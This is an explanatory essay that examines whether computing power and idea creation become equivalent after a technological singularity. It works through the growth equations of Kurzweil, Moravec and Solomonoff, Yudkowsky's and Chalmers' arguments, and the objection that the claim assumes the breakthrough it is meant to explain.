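# The claim that computing power and idea creation become equivalent after a technological singularity

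## What does it mean to say that computing power and idea creation become equivalent?

A technological singularity, in the sense that the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil popularized, is a future period of technological change so fast that it breaks with earlier human history. Kurzweil and other writers expect machines to bring it about by taking over the work of research. If machines do this, it seems to follow that twice the computing power would do twice the research. New ideas would then arrive in proportion to the amount of computation, and only computation would limit how fast they came.

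The equivalence claim is that the growth of knowledge depends only on the amount of computation. Kurzweil assumes this in a set of equations from 2001, though he does not use the word "equivalent" himself. The claim does not mean that a calculation is itself an idea. It means that anyone who knows how much computation the world runs can work out how many new ideas it will get, and anyone who wants more ideas only has to buy more computation.

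Computing performance is the number of calculations per second that a unit of cost buys. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) calls this V and multiplies it by N, the world's spending on computers, to get total computation. W is the stock of useful knowledge, and idea creation is the rate at which that stock grows, dW/dt. A civilization that kept all its knowledge but learned nothing new would have a large W and a dW/dt of zero.

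Kurzweil's own W covers only the knowledge that goes into designing and building computers, while the equivalence claim extends it to knowledge of every kind. Engineers design chips on computers, so better chips help directly with designing the next ones. Further argument is needed to show that better chips would advance medicine or geology as readily.

The breakthrough is the arrival of the first machines able to do all the intellectual work of research that now needs people. This work includes choosing a problem, noticing that a result looks odd and giving up on a method that will never work. If a machine does everything except choose the problem, the pace of research still depends on the people who choose it. The equivalence claim applies only after the breakthrough, so the main objection to it is that its supporters use it to predict or explain the breakthrough while already assuming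 that the breakthrough happens.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defines the singularity as technology changing human life so fast and so deeply that there is no going back. He places it well after the first machines with human-level ability, so it is a different event from the breakthrough.

### Proportionality and sufficiency

The equivalence claim combines two claims that are easily confused. The first, proportionality, is that idea creation is proportional to computation, so doubling computation while holding everything else fixed doubles idea creation. The second, sufficiency, is that only computation limits idea creation.

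Proportionality can hold even when sufficiency fails. Imagine an observatory whose computers search each night's images for unknown asteroids. With 1,000 computers and 200 clear nights a year, the astronomers find 100 asteroids. With 2,000 computers, the search picks up fainter objects and they find 200, and with 4,000 they find 400, so discoveries are exactly proportional to computing power. But the astronomers also need clear nights. With only 100 a year, they find half as many asteroids, and with none, they find nothing even with a million computers. Sufficiency fails because clear nights are a bottleneck, an input to progress that more computation cannot replace.

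Evidence that idea creation rises in proportion to computing power is therefore not evidence that computing power alone is enough to create ideas. If an astronomer plotted discoveries against computers over years of steady weather, the plot would be a perfect straight line. The astronomer might well conclude that only computers mattered, because the plot couldn't show the effect of weather that never varied.

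Computing power can also be sufficient for creating ideas without the number of ideas growing in proportion to it. In slides for a talk, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (2005) considered what might happen if the singularity does not occur. He suggested that the maximum effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. For example, if hardware of power 1,000 supports software of effectiveness 3, then hardware of power 1,000,000 supports 6, and reaching 12 takes hardware of power 1 trillion. If idea creation were proportional to software effectiveness, hardware alone would determine how many ideas there were, without being limited by experiments or materials, but each doubling of idea creation would require squaring the computing power. Vinge offered this only as a possibility, and still considered the singularity the most likely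 non-catastrophic future.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the subject through *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam's (1958) memorial article on his friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the acceleration of technology, which appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The wording is Ulam's, though later writers, including Kurzweil, print it as von Neumann's own. Ulam did not mention thinking machines in his account of the conversation, and Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, remarked that von Neumann still seemed to have normal progress in mind.

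The link between machine intelligence and the growth of knowledge in general dates back at least to the British mathematician I. J. Good (1962). He imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby and then, for a little more money, of a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how its own parts worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. At that stage, he wrote, there would be "an explosive development in science".

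In 1965 Good made the argument more rigorous, in a passage that both Vinge and Kurzweil quote. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good did not need to say how much computation this would take, because his definition already included the ability to do every kind of intellectual work.

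Vinge called the intelligence explosion the singularity. At a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993, he argued that progress would become much faster once intelligence greater than ours was driving it, and that this progress would include creating still greater intelligence on a still shorter timescale. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, though he expected the software to take many false starts.

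Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds that technologies grow exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. In Good's and Vinge's accounts, a new kind of mind sets off the explosion, whereas Kurzweil regards the acceleration as already under way, in computers as in the evolution of life before them. He measures it in calculations per second for a given sum of money. Nobody could state the equivalence claim without a measure of this sort, because equating computing power with idea creation requires a way to quantify computing power.

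Kurzweil's forecasts center on two dates. He predicts that by 2029 a machine will pass the Turing test, meaning that people conversing with it by text will be unable to tell it from a human being. He made this forecast in 1999 and repeated it in 2005 and again in 2024, in *The Singularity is Nearer*. This is his date for human-level AI and the closest he comes to dating the breakthrough, although holding a conversation and doing research are different tests. Kurzweil thinks the gap between them is small, because he expects that a machine good enough to pass would have to hide its superiority in most fields. If it solved any mathematical problem instantly, for example, people would know it was a machine.

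Kurzweil dates the singularity to around 2045 by counting calculations. The research group AI Impacts sets out his steps, with page numbers, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. He estimates that all living human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations per second, and projects that $1,000 will buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s. The world will by then be spending at least a trillion dollars a year on computers, a billion times that amount, so each year's new machines will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He rejects an earlier date in the early 2030s, when a year's production would roughly match the capacity of all human brains, because the expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough. AI Impacts found it unclear why matching humanity's capacity would not transform the world but exceeding it a billion times would, and the threshold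 does look arbitrary.

The calculation shows why Kurzweil puts sixteen years between human-level machines, which he expects in 2029, and the singularity. He thinks the quantity of computation still has to grow. Vinge thought the world might be unrecognizable a month or two after the first superhuman mind appeared, or even a day or two. He attributed the change almost entirely to the arrival of that mind, whereas Kurzweil gives at least as much weight to the amount of computation, and his view leads to the equivalence claim.

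### A thousand scientists

Kurzweil argues for this with an illustration that appears in the 2001 essay and, almost unchanged, in the 2005 book. He says progress clearly could not keep speeding up after it outran human thought if people stayed as they are. He then imagines 1,000 scientists, each 1,000 times more intelligent than today's and working 1,000 times faster because their brains are mostly electronic. A calendar year would be like a millennium for them, and they would use some of that time to make themselves more intelligent and faster. Once they were a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, an hour would bring a century of progress.

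A year multiplied by 1,000 is a millennium, and an hour multiplied by a million is about 114 years. Both results depend only on speed, not on the number of scientists or their intelligence. Kurzweil is therefore being modest in one respect, because cleverer scientists ought to get more out of each hour.

Kurzweil's claim about progress is not modest. He says a year would be like a millennium for the scientists, which describes how much thinking they could do in that time. He also says an hour would bring a century of progress, which describes change in the world outside their heads. He moves from the first claim to the second without comment, but that step is sound only if faster thinking produces faster progress.

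If a year-long project is nine-tenths thinking and one-tenth waiting for an experiment to run, making the thinking 1,000 times faster would cut it from about 328 days to about eight hours. The experiment would still take 36 or 37 days, so the whole project would go about ten times as fast. That would be wonderful, but it is a hundredth of the speedup in the illustration. A tenth is also a small share for waiting, and a larger share would make the speedup smaller.

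Kurzweil could reply that he expects nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules, to let machines rearrange matter far faster than people can. That would also shorten the wait for physical experiments. Pure mathematics involves hardly any such waiting, so the assumption may be close to true in some fields. To hold generally, though, it needs a separate forecast about the physical side of research, which does not follow from faster thinking.

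Kurzweil's illustration also assumes that the thousand minds can already do science before he speeds them up. Vinge called a mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's life. Presumably it would not, since speed multiplies only what a mind can already do. The illustration is a reasonable picture of what might happen once artificial scientists exist, but it gives no reason to expect that more computing power would produce them.

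### What Kurzweil does not claim

Kurzweil expects technological growth rates to stay finite, however steep the curve looks to people living through it, although critics often take the singularity to be a prediction of infinite growth. The word does have that sense in mathematics, where 1/x grows past every finite limit as x shrinks towards zero. Kurzweil uses this example himself but says technology will not behave that way. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, a reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) explained that his metaphor is the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can hardly see. He also agreed with Kelly that the singularity is not a discrete event. Kurzweil was still calling the term a metaphor in 2024.

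Kurzweil also denies that computation is enough by itself. In 2001 he wrote that the singularity results "not from the exponential explosion of computation alone" but from many technologies acting on one another, such as genetics, communications and miniaturization. In the same essay he called hardware equal to the brain's "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human levels of ability, because the software matters as well. He also granted that intelligence doesn't depend only on brain size or computer capacity.

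Most of these concessions concern the period before the singularity, so they weaken the equivalence claim less than one might expect. A person can hold that the world needs software, brain science and nanotechnology to reach the singularity, and also that ideas will follow computation afterward. Kurzweil says that human mental speeds will no longer limit technological change in that later period, but this does not rule out other limits. He accepts that the matter and energy available for computing will eventually be a limit, and in 2001 he expected this to become an issue within a couple of centuries. That would restrict the amount of computation, but it does not affect whether computation is enough to produce ideas. A shortage of experiments would limit ideas rather than computation, and his 2001 equations for the growth of knowledge have no term for it.

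## How do the equations turn computing power into knowledge?

Kurzweil's model of accelerating returns starts from two equations, one for how knowledge improves computers and one for how computers produce knowledge. He published them in his 2001 essay and reworked them in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*.

The first equation is

V = c1 × W

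Computing performance V is proportional to W, the stock of knowledge about building computers, so V = c1W, where c1 is a constant. If engineers know twice as much, a dollar buys twice as many calculations per second. Kurzweil calls this assumption conservative because the effects of inventions usually multiply. For example, a circuit that doubles a computer's speed and an algorithm that halves the work together make the computer four times as effective, but it would be only three times as effective if the gains were added.

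The second equation is

dW/dt = c2 × V

In the equation that expresses the equivalence claim, new knowledge arrives at a rate proportional to computing performance, V. The right-hand side contains only V and a constant, so the equation assumes both that the rate is proportional to computing performance and that producing knowledge requires no other input.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c1c2 × W. Knowledge grows in proportion to itself, like money at compound interest, so

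W = W0 × e^(c1c2 t)

where W0 is the knowledge at the start. V grows at the same percentage rate. If c1c2 is 0.35 per year, for example, both double about every two years.

In 2001 Kurzweil listed the two equations as assumptions of his model, but in 2005 he called them "initial observations". The earlier label is more accurate, because he has data on V but no separate measurement of W. Without that measurement, V = c1 × W only defines knowledge as computing performance in different units, and dW/dt = c2 × V then means only that V grows by a constant percentage each year. Price records can confirm that V grew this way, but not that computers, rather than engineers, caused the growth.

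The 2006 blog parody *kurzweil proves that amount of love in* makes a similar point by changing only the symbols and a few words of Kurzweil's argument. It assumes that happiness is proportional to the amount of love in the world, and that love increases faster when people are happier. From these assumptions, algebra exactly as good as Kurzweil's shows that the amount of love grows exponentially.

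Kurzweil applies the equations to the whole twentieth century as well as to the time after the singularity. On the curve he fits to his data, $1,000 bought 0.00001 calculations per second in 1900, or one calculation every 28 hours. Such machines can't have done much of the research that led to their successors. By 2000 computers were certainly helping. On a page for the book's fifteenth anniversary, Kurzweil (2020) pointed out that engineers designed the first computers on paper, but computers now work out many details of the next generation's design. This shows that computers contribute to dW/dt, but the equation requires them to contribute all of it.

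### Adding the money

A plain exponential did not match Kurzweil's data. By his count, computing performance doubled every three years early in the century, every two years in the middle and every year by the end. To explain the speeding up, he added N, the world's spending on computation, and assumed that it grows exponentially too:

N = c3 × e^(c4 t)

He then made new knowledge proportional to total computation:

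dW/dt = c2 × N × V

With V = c1 × W this becomes dW/dt = c1c2c3 × e^(c4 t) × W, and the solution is

W = W0 × exp((c1c2c3/c4) × e^(c4 t))

where exp(x) is another way of writing e^x, and W0 is now just a constant that sets the scale. This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The reason is that the percentage growth rate of knowledge equals c1c2 × N, so it rises in step with spending. Suppose knowledge doubles every two years and spending doubles every ten. After ten years knowledge doubles every year, and after another ten it doubles every six months.

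Kurzweil's 2001 essay gives the solution as a constant times (C3^(C6 t))^(C7 t) and mistakenly calls it a double exponential. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the expression is a constant times C3^(C6 C7 t²), an exponential of t squared. Its growth rate rises linearly (1, 2, 3, 4), while that of a double exponential rises exponentially (1, 2, 4, 8). Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* repeats the error in its review of the model. The error matters little, because the curve Kurzweil fitted to his data in 2001 was a double exponential, and the 2005 appendix has the right form.

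We can also check the model against actual spending. On the fitted curve, the growth rate of computing performance rises by a factor of 3.4 over the century. In the model, that growth rate is proportional to spending, so spending should also have risen by a factor of 3.4, or about 1.2% a year. Kurzweil put the world's spending on computation at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. Dividing by 3.4 gives around $300 billion a year spent on calculating machines in 1900, which is obviously too high.

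Spending actually grew far faster than 1.2% a year, so according to the equations progress should have accelerated far more than it did. Some part of the equations must therefore be wrong. Perhaps each extra unit of computation yielded less knowledge as the century went on, or each unit of knowledge improved computers less. The simplest explanation is that people did most of the research, so the amount of computation made little difference to its pace. Growth in spending does not explain a double exponential in the way Kurzweil's equation requires, though the data may well follow one.

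### People, computers and both together

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) gave people a place in the mathematics. He chose his units so that the constants disappear, and he replaced V = c1 × W with

V = exp(W)

Each equal addition to knowledge now multiplies computing performance by the same factor. Moravec was thinking of independent inventions, such as a faster sorting method, a processor that does more with the same number of switches, and a circuit technology that packs twice as many switches into the same space. If each doubles performance, ten together multiply it by 1,024. Kurzweil had the same kind of invention in mind when he called V = c1 × W conservative.

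In the first of Moravec's three cases, people do all the research at a steady pace, so dW/dt = 1. Knowledge grows linearly, W = t, and computing performance grows exponentially, V = exp(t). This is ordinary Moore's law, the steady doubling that chipmakers achieved for decades by fitting more transistors onto a chip.

Moravec's first case, in which computers do none of the research, gives the same kind of curve as Kurzweil's model without spending, in which they do all of it. So a century of exponential growth in computing is no evidence that computers create the ideas.

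If computers do all the research, dW/dt = V, and the solution is V = −1/t, where time t is negative and counts up to zero. When one unit of time remains, V is 1, and when a thousandth of a unit remains, V is 1,000. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and V reaches infinity at a definite date, t = 0. This is called a finite-time singularity.

Moravec thought the most realistic case was the one in which people keep working steadily while computers add more and more:

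dW/dt = 1 + V

The 1 is what people contribute, so V measures the computers' contribution as a multiple of the people's. The solution is V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1). Rearranging it gives the time left before infinity as ln(1 + 1/V), where ln is the natural logarithm. The unit of time is however long people alone would take to multiply computing performance by e, which is about 2.7. If people alone double it every two years, the unit is about 2.9 years, and the model gives these figures:

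| Computers' contribution compared with people's | Time computing performance takes to double at that pace | Time left before infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.00 years | 20 years |
| 1% | 1.98 years | 13 years |
| 10% | 1.8 years | 7 years |
| The same | 1 year | 2 years |
| 10 times as much | 66 days | 100 days |
| 100 times as much | 7 days | 10 or 11 days |

The early rows show hardly any sign of the model's breakdown. Thirteen years before it, the doubling time has shortened by only about a week, too little for anyone to detect in real price data. Computers take a little over 11 years to go from contributing 1% as much as people to contributing the same amount, and the model breaks down two years after that. People alone would have brought performance to the level it reaches when the contributions are equal in a little over 13 years, so the computers save only two years.

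These dates depend on the assumption that V = exp(W), which Moravec thought "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, so the benefits don't simply multiply. Searching a growing stock of knowledge also takes more and more computation. He therefore tried weaker assumptions. The equations still produced a singularity when V grew only as the exponential of the square root of W, or even of its fourth root. When V was equal to W, which is Kurzweil's assumption, growth was exponential and there was no singularity.

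The singularity returned with V = W², which surprised him because he had expected such mild feedback not to produce one. He assumed that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in line with knowledge, so total computing power grew as knowledge squared. If knowledge starts at zero, the solution is W = tan(t), which reaches infinity at t = π/2.

### When does growth reach infinity?

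The boundary lies just above V = W, as Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, worked out. Suppose that

dW/dt = W^a

A stock of size W doubles by adding another W. It grows at a rate of roughly W^a, so doubling takes a time roughly proportional to W^(1−a). If a is 1, every doubling takes equally long, and growth is exponential. If a is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and growth is slower than exponential. If a is more than 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite period, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never adds up to more than 1. Starting from W = 1, W reaches infinity at t = 1/(a − 1).

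Growth still reaches infinity when the exponent a is only slightly above 1, but it can take a long time. If the first doubling takes two years, growth reaches infinity after four years when a is 2, about 30 years when a is 1.1 and about 290 years when a is 1.01. At first, all three would look much like ordinary exponential growth.

Moravec also found a function that grows slightly faster than W without producing a singularity:

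dW/dt = W × (1 + ln W)

Its solution, W = exp(e^t − 1), is a double exponential, which grows very fast but stays finite at every date. Squaring the factor in brackets brings the singularity back.

Kurzweil prefers the version with the plain logarithm, and in 2005 he gave three reasons. He found infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy appear to be finite. The historical trend matched a double exponential. He also thought the logarithm represented a network effect. He took the internet's value to each user to be proportional to the logarithm of the number of users, because doubling the internet's size raises that value but does not double it.

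The network argument is the weakest of the three. It concerns how much users benefit from a network, and Kurzweil doesn't show that the rate of discovery follows the same rule. His argument from finite resources is a good reason to expect the equations with singularities to fail before they reach infinity, but not to think they are wrong earlier. Sandberg argued that a model with a finite-time singularity can still describe present or near-future growth accurately. Finite matter and energy would also stop double exponential growth, because it would eventually exceed any finite limit.

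Kurzweil's treatment of spending is a more serious problem. He writes that people deploy more resources to advance computing as it becomes more cost-effective. In his equation, though, spending (N) depends only on the date and would keep growing at the same rate if computers stopped improving. Sandberg questioned this and argued that any positive feedback from knowledge to spending would give the model a finite-time singularity.

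Sandberg is right if spending rises as any fixed power of knowledge. If N is proportional to W^0.1, for instance, the exponent a becomes 1.1 and growth reaches infinity. A weaker response, such as N = 1 + ln W, avoids this and restores Kurzweil's double exponential, but a thousandfold increase in knowledge then adds only about seven units to spending, however large spending already is. Kurzweil's finite growth rates therefore depend on investors responding very weakly to better computers, and he gives no evidence that they do.

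The choice affects how Kurzweil can date the singularity. If the equation has a finite-time singularity, it also gives the date. A double exponential has no special point, so he has to choose a threshold, which is why he counts human brains to arrive at 2045.

### Counting researchers instead of calculations

Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of the theory of machine learning, had already reached infinity by a different route. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) began his equations at the point where a machine already has about a person's ability to solve problems in fields such as mathematics and science. He let C stand for the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and set it to 1 at the start. He let x stand for the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and R for yearly spending on AI computers. Then

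dC/dt = R × x

because spending buys artificial researchers, and

d(ln x)/dt = A × C

because researchers make computing cheaper. Solomonoff set the constant A so that a community of size 1 doubles x every four years. A community of size 2 would then double it in two. Combining the equations gives

dC/dt = A(C² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the C², growth becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive spending. When R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines with the capacity of the whole human community, and growth becomes infinite after about four and a half years. Cutting spending to a tenth of that (R = 0.1) extends the time to about 11 years, and cutting it to a hundredth (R = 0.01) extends it to a little over 21, less than five times as long as when R is 1.

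In an example with prices, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines, enough to match the computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion. He expected the price to fall about a thousandfold in 40 years, to $100 million for all 10,000. Spending $10 million a year from then on gives R = 0.1, and therefore a wait of 11 years.

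He did not believe in the infinity, and took it as a sign that the equations stop being valid as they approach it. He worried most about the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, since this had so far depended on radically new technologies. But he thought it very likely that the community's capacity would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. In an afterthought, he suggested that his model might understate the growth. He argued that a machine with n times the capacity should be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share ideas far more fully than human colleagues can.

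In Solomonoff's model, computing power creates ideas only because the model assumes that each machine already works as a researcher. Kurzweil's equation, dW/dt = c2 × V, has knowledge (W) growing in proportion to computing power (V) without that assumption. Neither model allows for ideas becoming harder to find.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a simpler version in a 1996 text, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter quotes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). Suppose computing speeds double every two years, and machines with human abilities take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the ones after that take six months, three months and so on. The whole infinite series of doublings would take four years. Hutter considers this the most compelling argument for a singularity, though he expects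 physics to rule out a literal infinity.

Moravec's equations give a shorter time from the same starting point of parity and a two-year doubling. If computers work alone, computing power becomes infinite in 2.9 years, because the computers speed up continuously rather than only at the end of each doubling. If people keep working as well, it takes two years.

The argument's baseline may already include help from computers. In the mailing-list post *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) quoted Yudkowsky's description of past progress as the work of "constant, unenhanced minds". Damien Sullivan (1998) objected in the same thread that programs already helped engineers lay out and simulate chips, so each generation of chips was helping to design the next. If he is right, the two-year doubling does not measure what people achieve alone. Anyone who treats it that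 way and then adds the computers' contribution counts part of that contribution twice.

Yudkowsky (1998) replied to Hanson that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback and that it was "not a technical argument". He found it implausible as a forecast, partly because nothing justified continuing the doubling forever. He also considered it pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in intelligence as opposed to speed.

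*Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) considers what would happen if engineers at the chipmaker Intel had to use computers from ten years earlier. With a doubling every 18 months, those computers would be about 100 times weaker. If Kurzweil's equation, dW/dt = c2 × V, held for Intel, its research would slow to about a hundredth of its usual pace. Yudkowsky guessed that the doubling time would increase from 18 months to about 19, because he did not think computing power was what limited the engineers.

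Yudkowsky admitted this was a guess, and he didn't work at Intel. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip design on hardware that old. Yudkowsky answered that Intel could link many old machines together at a modest cost, though he conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be harder. But even if the commenter was right that engineers need modern computers, it wouldn't follow that twice the computing power lets them invent twice as fast.

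Now suppose the engineers are themselves software running on the chips they design. Yudkowsky wrote y for the years of research that they experience, and assumed that computing speed grows as e^y. Then

dy/dt = e^y

which is the same equation as Moravec's case of computers alone. Yudkowsky called the scenario not even slightly realistic. It requires robots whose hands and sensors speed up along with the chips, for example. Within it, though, giving the engineers chips from six doublings in the future makes research 64 times as fast, just as Kurzweil's equation predicts. That equation fits engineers who run on computers, but Kurzweil applied it to a century of engineers who only used them.

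## Does the argument assume the breakthrough it is meant to explain?

If ideas follow computation only where machines do the research, the equivalence claim is true only in a world that already has such machines. It is then a poor basis for predicting that they will arrive. The circularity objection has four steps:

1. Idea creation follows computation only if machines can do all the intellectual work of research.
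2. The first machines that can do all this work are the breakthrough.
3. So the equivalence claim holds only after the breakthrough.
4. So the equivalence claim cannot show that the breakthrough will come.

A mayor who planned to pay for a city's first bridge with its own tolls would be making the same mistake. The tolls might pay for a second bridge, but the city can't collect any until the first one is open.

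These four steps are a reconstruction. Several of Kurzweil's critics come close to them but make different complaints. Some say he needs a further argument about software, and others say he extends trends too far. A good answer to one complaint may not answer the others.

### Is Kurzweil arguing in a circle?

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil got his dates by fitting a curve to the speed and price of 49 calculators and computers. From the curve he read that $1,000 would buy the capacity of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049. Anyone can extend a price curve without knowing who or what is bringing the price down, so he did not need to assume that ideas follow computation to get these dates. His argument would be circular if he had started from that assumption and concluded that machines will one day do research. He argued separately that people would be able to find the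 software.

Kurzweil's equations explain the curve and give him a reason to trust that it will continue. The argument is close to circular here. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recalls asking Kurzweil about a chart on which a $1,000 computer matched one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion, all on the same historical trend. He asked whether it made sense to extend a trend produced by human engineers into a time when far more powerful minds existed. Kurzweil answered that machine superintelligence was exactly what would keep the trend going.

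So growth in computing leads to superintelligence, and superintelligence keeps computing growing. That is a feedback loop rather than a fallacy. Chickens lay eggs and eggs hatch into chickens, and a farmer can say so without arguing in a circle. He goes wrong only if he has neither a chicken nor an egg and offers the cycle as proof that he will soon have both. Kurzweil has a separate account of how the cycle starts, which is that people will copy the design of the brain. (Yudkowsky warns that Kurzweil was answering on the spot and may have changed his mind since.)

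The word "singularity" makes it easy to miss a circularity in the argument. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) concludes that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century includes superintelligence, acceleration and a break in history. When the word is used this way, the claim that superhuman minds will exist after the singularity is true by definition, so it does not help anyone predict the singularity.

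### What Good and Chalmers assume

An argument can openly assume the breakthrough without being weaker for it. For example, "If the dam breaks, the village will flood" is useful to know, and pointing out that it assumes a broken dam does not refute it.

Good argued in this conditional way. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once "a machine is designed that is good enough", people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. He made his better-known argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine and worked out what it could do. He treated how to build one as a separate question. He wrote that it would take more understanding of the human brain, of human thought or of both, and offered a theory of how the brain physically represents meaning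 and memory. If that theory is wrong, the intelligence explosion may come later or never, but the conditional could still be true.

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning into a numbered argument. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

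1. People will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers qualifies every step with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. He avoids defining a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial.

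The breakthrough falls between AI and AI+, because the average person can't do physics research. The argument would be circular only if it assumed machine research while trying to establish steps 1 and 2.

Chalmers gives two arguments for step 1. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it (simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behavior), and that the result would be AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Neither argument is about whether ideas follow from computation. Both support the possibility of AI more strongly than any timeline for it, and Chalmers allows that evolution may have needed enormous luck.

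Step 2 depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Machine learning probably is, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm and train the system for longer. A perfect emulation of a brain is only as intelligent as the brain, so emulation by itself leads to AI but not to AI+. But faster emulations, or large groups of them, might find an extendible method sooner than people would.

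This matters for the equivalence claim because Kurzweil expects to get the software by copying the brain. More computation would then produce more and faster artificial scientists, but somebody would have to improve on the copy to make them more intelligent.

To support step 3, Chalmers repeats Good's reasoning that each machine can design a better one, and adds that the gains will eventually amount to AI++. The weak point is his assumption that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that such growth assumptions lack enough support. He is objecting that the argument is weak, not that it is circular.

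Good and Chalmers escape the circularity objection partly because they don't make the equivalence claim. Chalmers reaches a conclusion about intelligence, not about computing power or the number of new ideas. He says it is a further question whether an ability such as doing science would grow along with machines' ability to design better machines, though he finds this more plausible for science than for happiness. He also thinks software has been the biggest bottleneck on the way to AI, so extrapolating hardware progress "is not a good guide" to when AI will arrive.

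He also gives a reason to doubt step 1 of the circularity objection. He points out that the process could in principle start with a system well below human level overall, as long as it could improve itself. For example, a program might be very bad at chemistry but able to do every part of AI research. More computation would produce more ideas about AI, and with enough of them the program might become able to do chemistry as well. Computation would then be producing ideas in one field before the breakthrough, and those ideas would help cause it.

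Chalmers thought it was not obvious that any system less intelligent than people would have this ability. If one does, a forecaster need only assume that machines will be able to do all AI research, rather than all research. But the forecaster still has to argue for that assumption, because the growth of computing power does not establish it.

### The missing premise about software

The argument needs a premise about software to conclude that cheap computing will lead to artificial scientists. A curve of computing performance shows how many calculations people will be able to afford, but not whether anyone will know which ones to run.

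*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) states that premise in an argument, versions of which it attributes to Moravec, Solomonoff and Vinge, among others. The argument is that processing power greater than the human brain's will become inexpensive within the next several decades. Once human-level processing power is inexpensive, researchers will probably develop software for human-level AI within another two decades. So human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. Of the two premises, only the second, about software, goes beyond what the hardware trend can establish.

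Whether that sentence makes the argument circular again depends on why one believes it. One possible reason is that cheap computing lets researchers try thousands of programs they could not afford to run before. That reason is not circular, because people still come up with the ideas. Another possible reason is that ideas in general, including those in the software, follow computation. That reason assumes the equivalence claim for a period when no machine can yet do research, which the circularity objection rules out.

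Kurzweil acknowledges that the argument depends on software as well as hardware. In the 2001 essay, he calls hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" as he turns to software, which he calls "even more salient". AI Impacts found the same position in his 2005 book, where he says the purpose of reverse engineering the brain is to understand the software of intelligence. He expects scanners to keep improving, as other information technologies have, and researchers to turn the scans quickly into working models.

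Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued in 2011 that this would not happen by 2045. According to the summary in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he said that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that getting the software would require a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or an equivalent built from scratch. He thought science would have to speed up massively to reach a detailed understanding of the brain by 2045.

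Artificial scientists could speed up the work of understanding the brain, but people need that understanding to build them. Kurzweil avoids this circularity by relying on human neuroscientists with better scanners and faster computers, though these may not be enough. *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007) judged that he had fleshed out one plausible scenario for human-level AI, but not the only one.

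In Mind Matters' *Will artificial intelligence design artificial super-intelligence?*, the engineer Eric Holloway objected that Kurzweil had not identified a path from today's improvements in AI to machines that improve themselves without limit. He compared this to driving towards Britain from his home in Maryland, which would get him only as far as the Atlantic coast. His request for the missing premise is fair, but he also concluded that no path exists, partly because processing a set of data can't add to the information it contains about something else. Yet a mathematician who proves a new theorem discovers something nobody knew without adding information to the axioms in this sense.

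Holloway's own argument is close to the equivalence claim. He wrote that, given unlimited data, the limit on AI is how fast machines can process it. He differs from Kurzweil mainly in expecting processors to stop improving.

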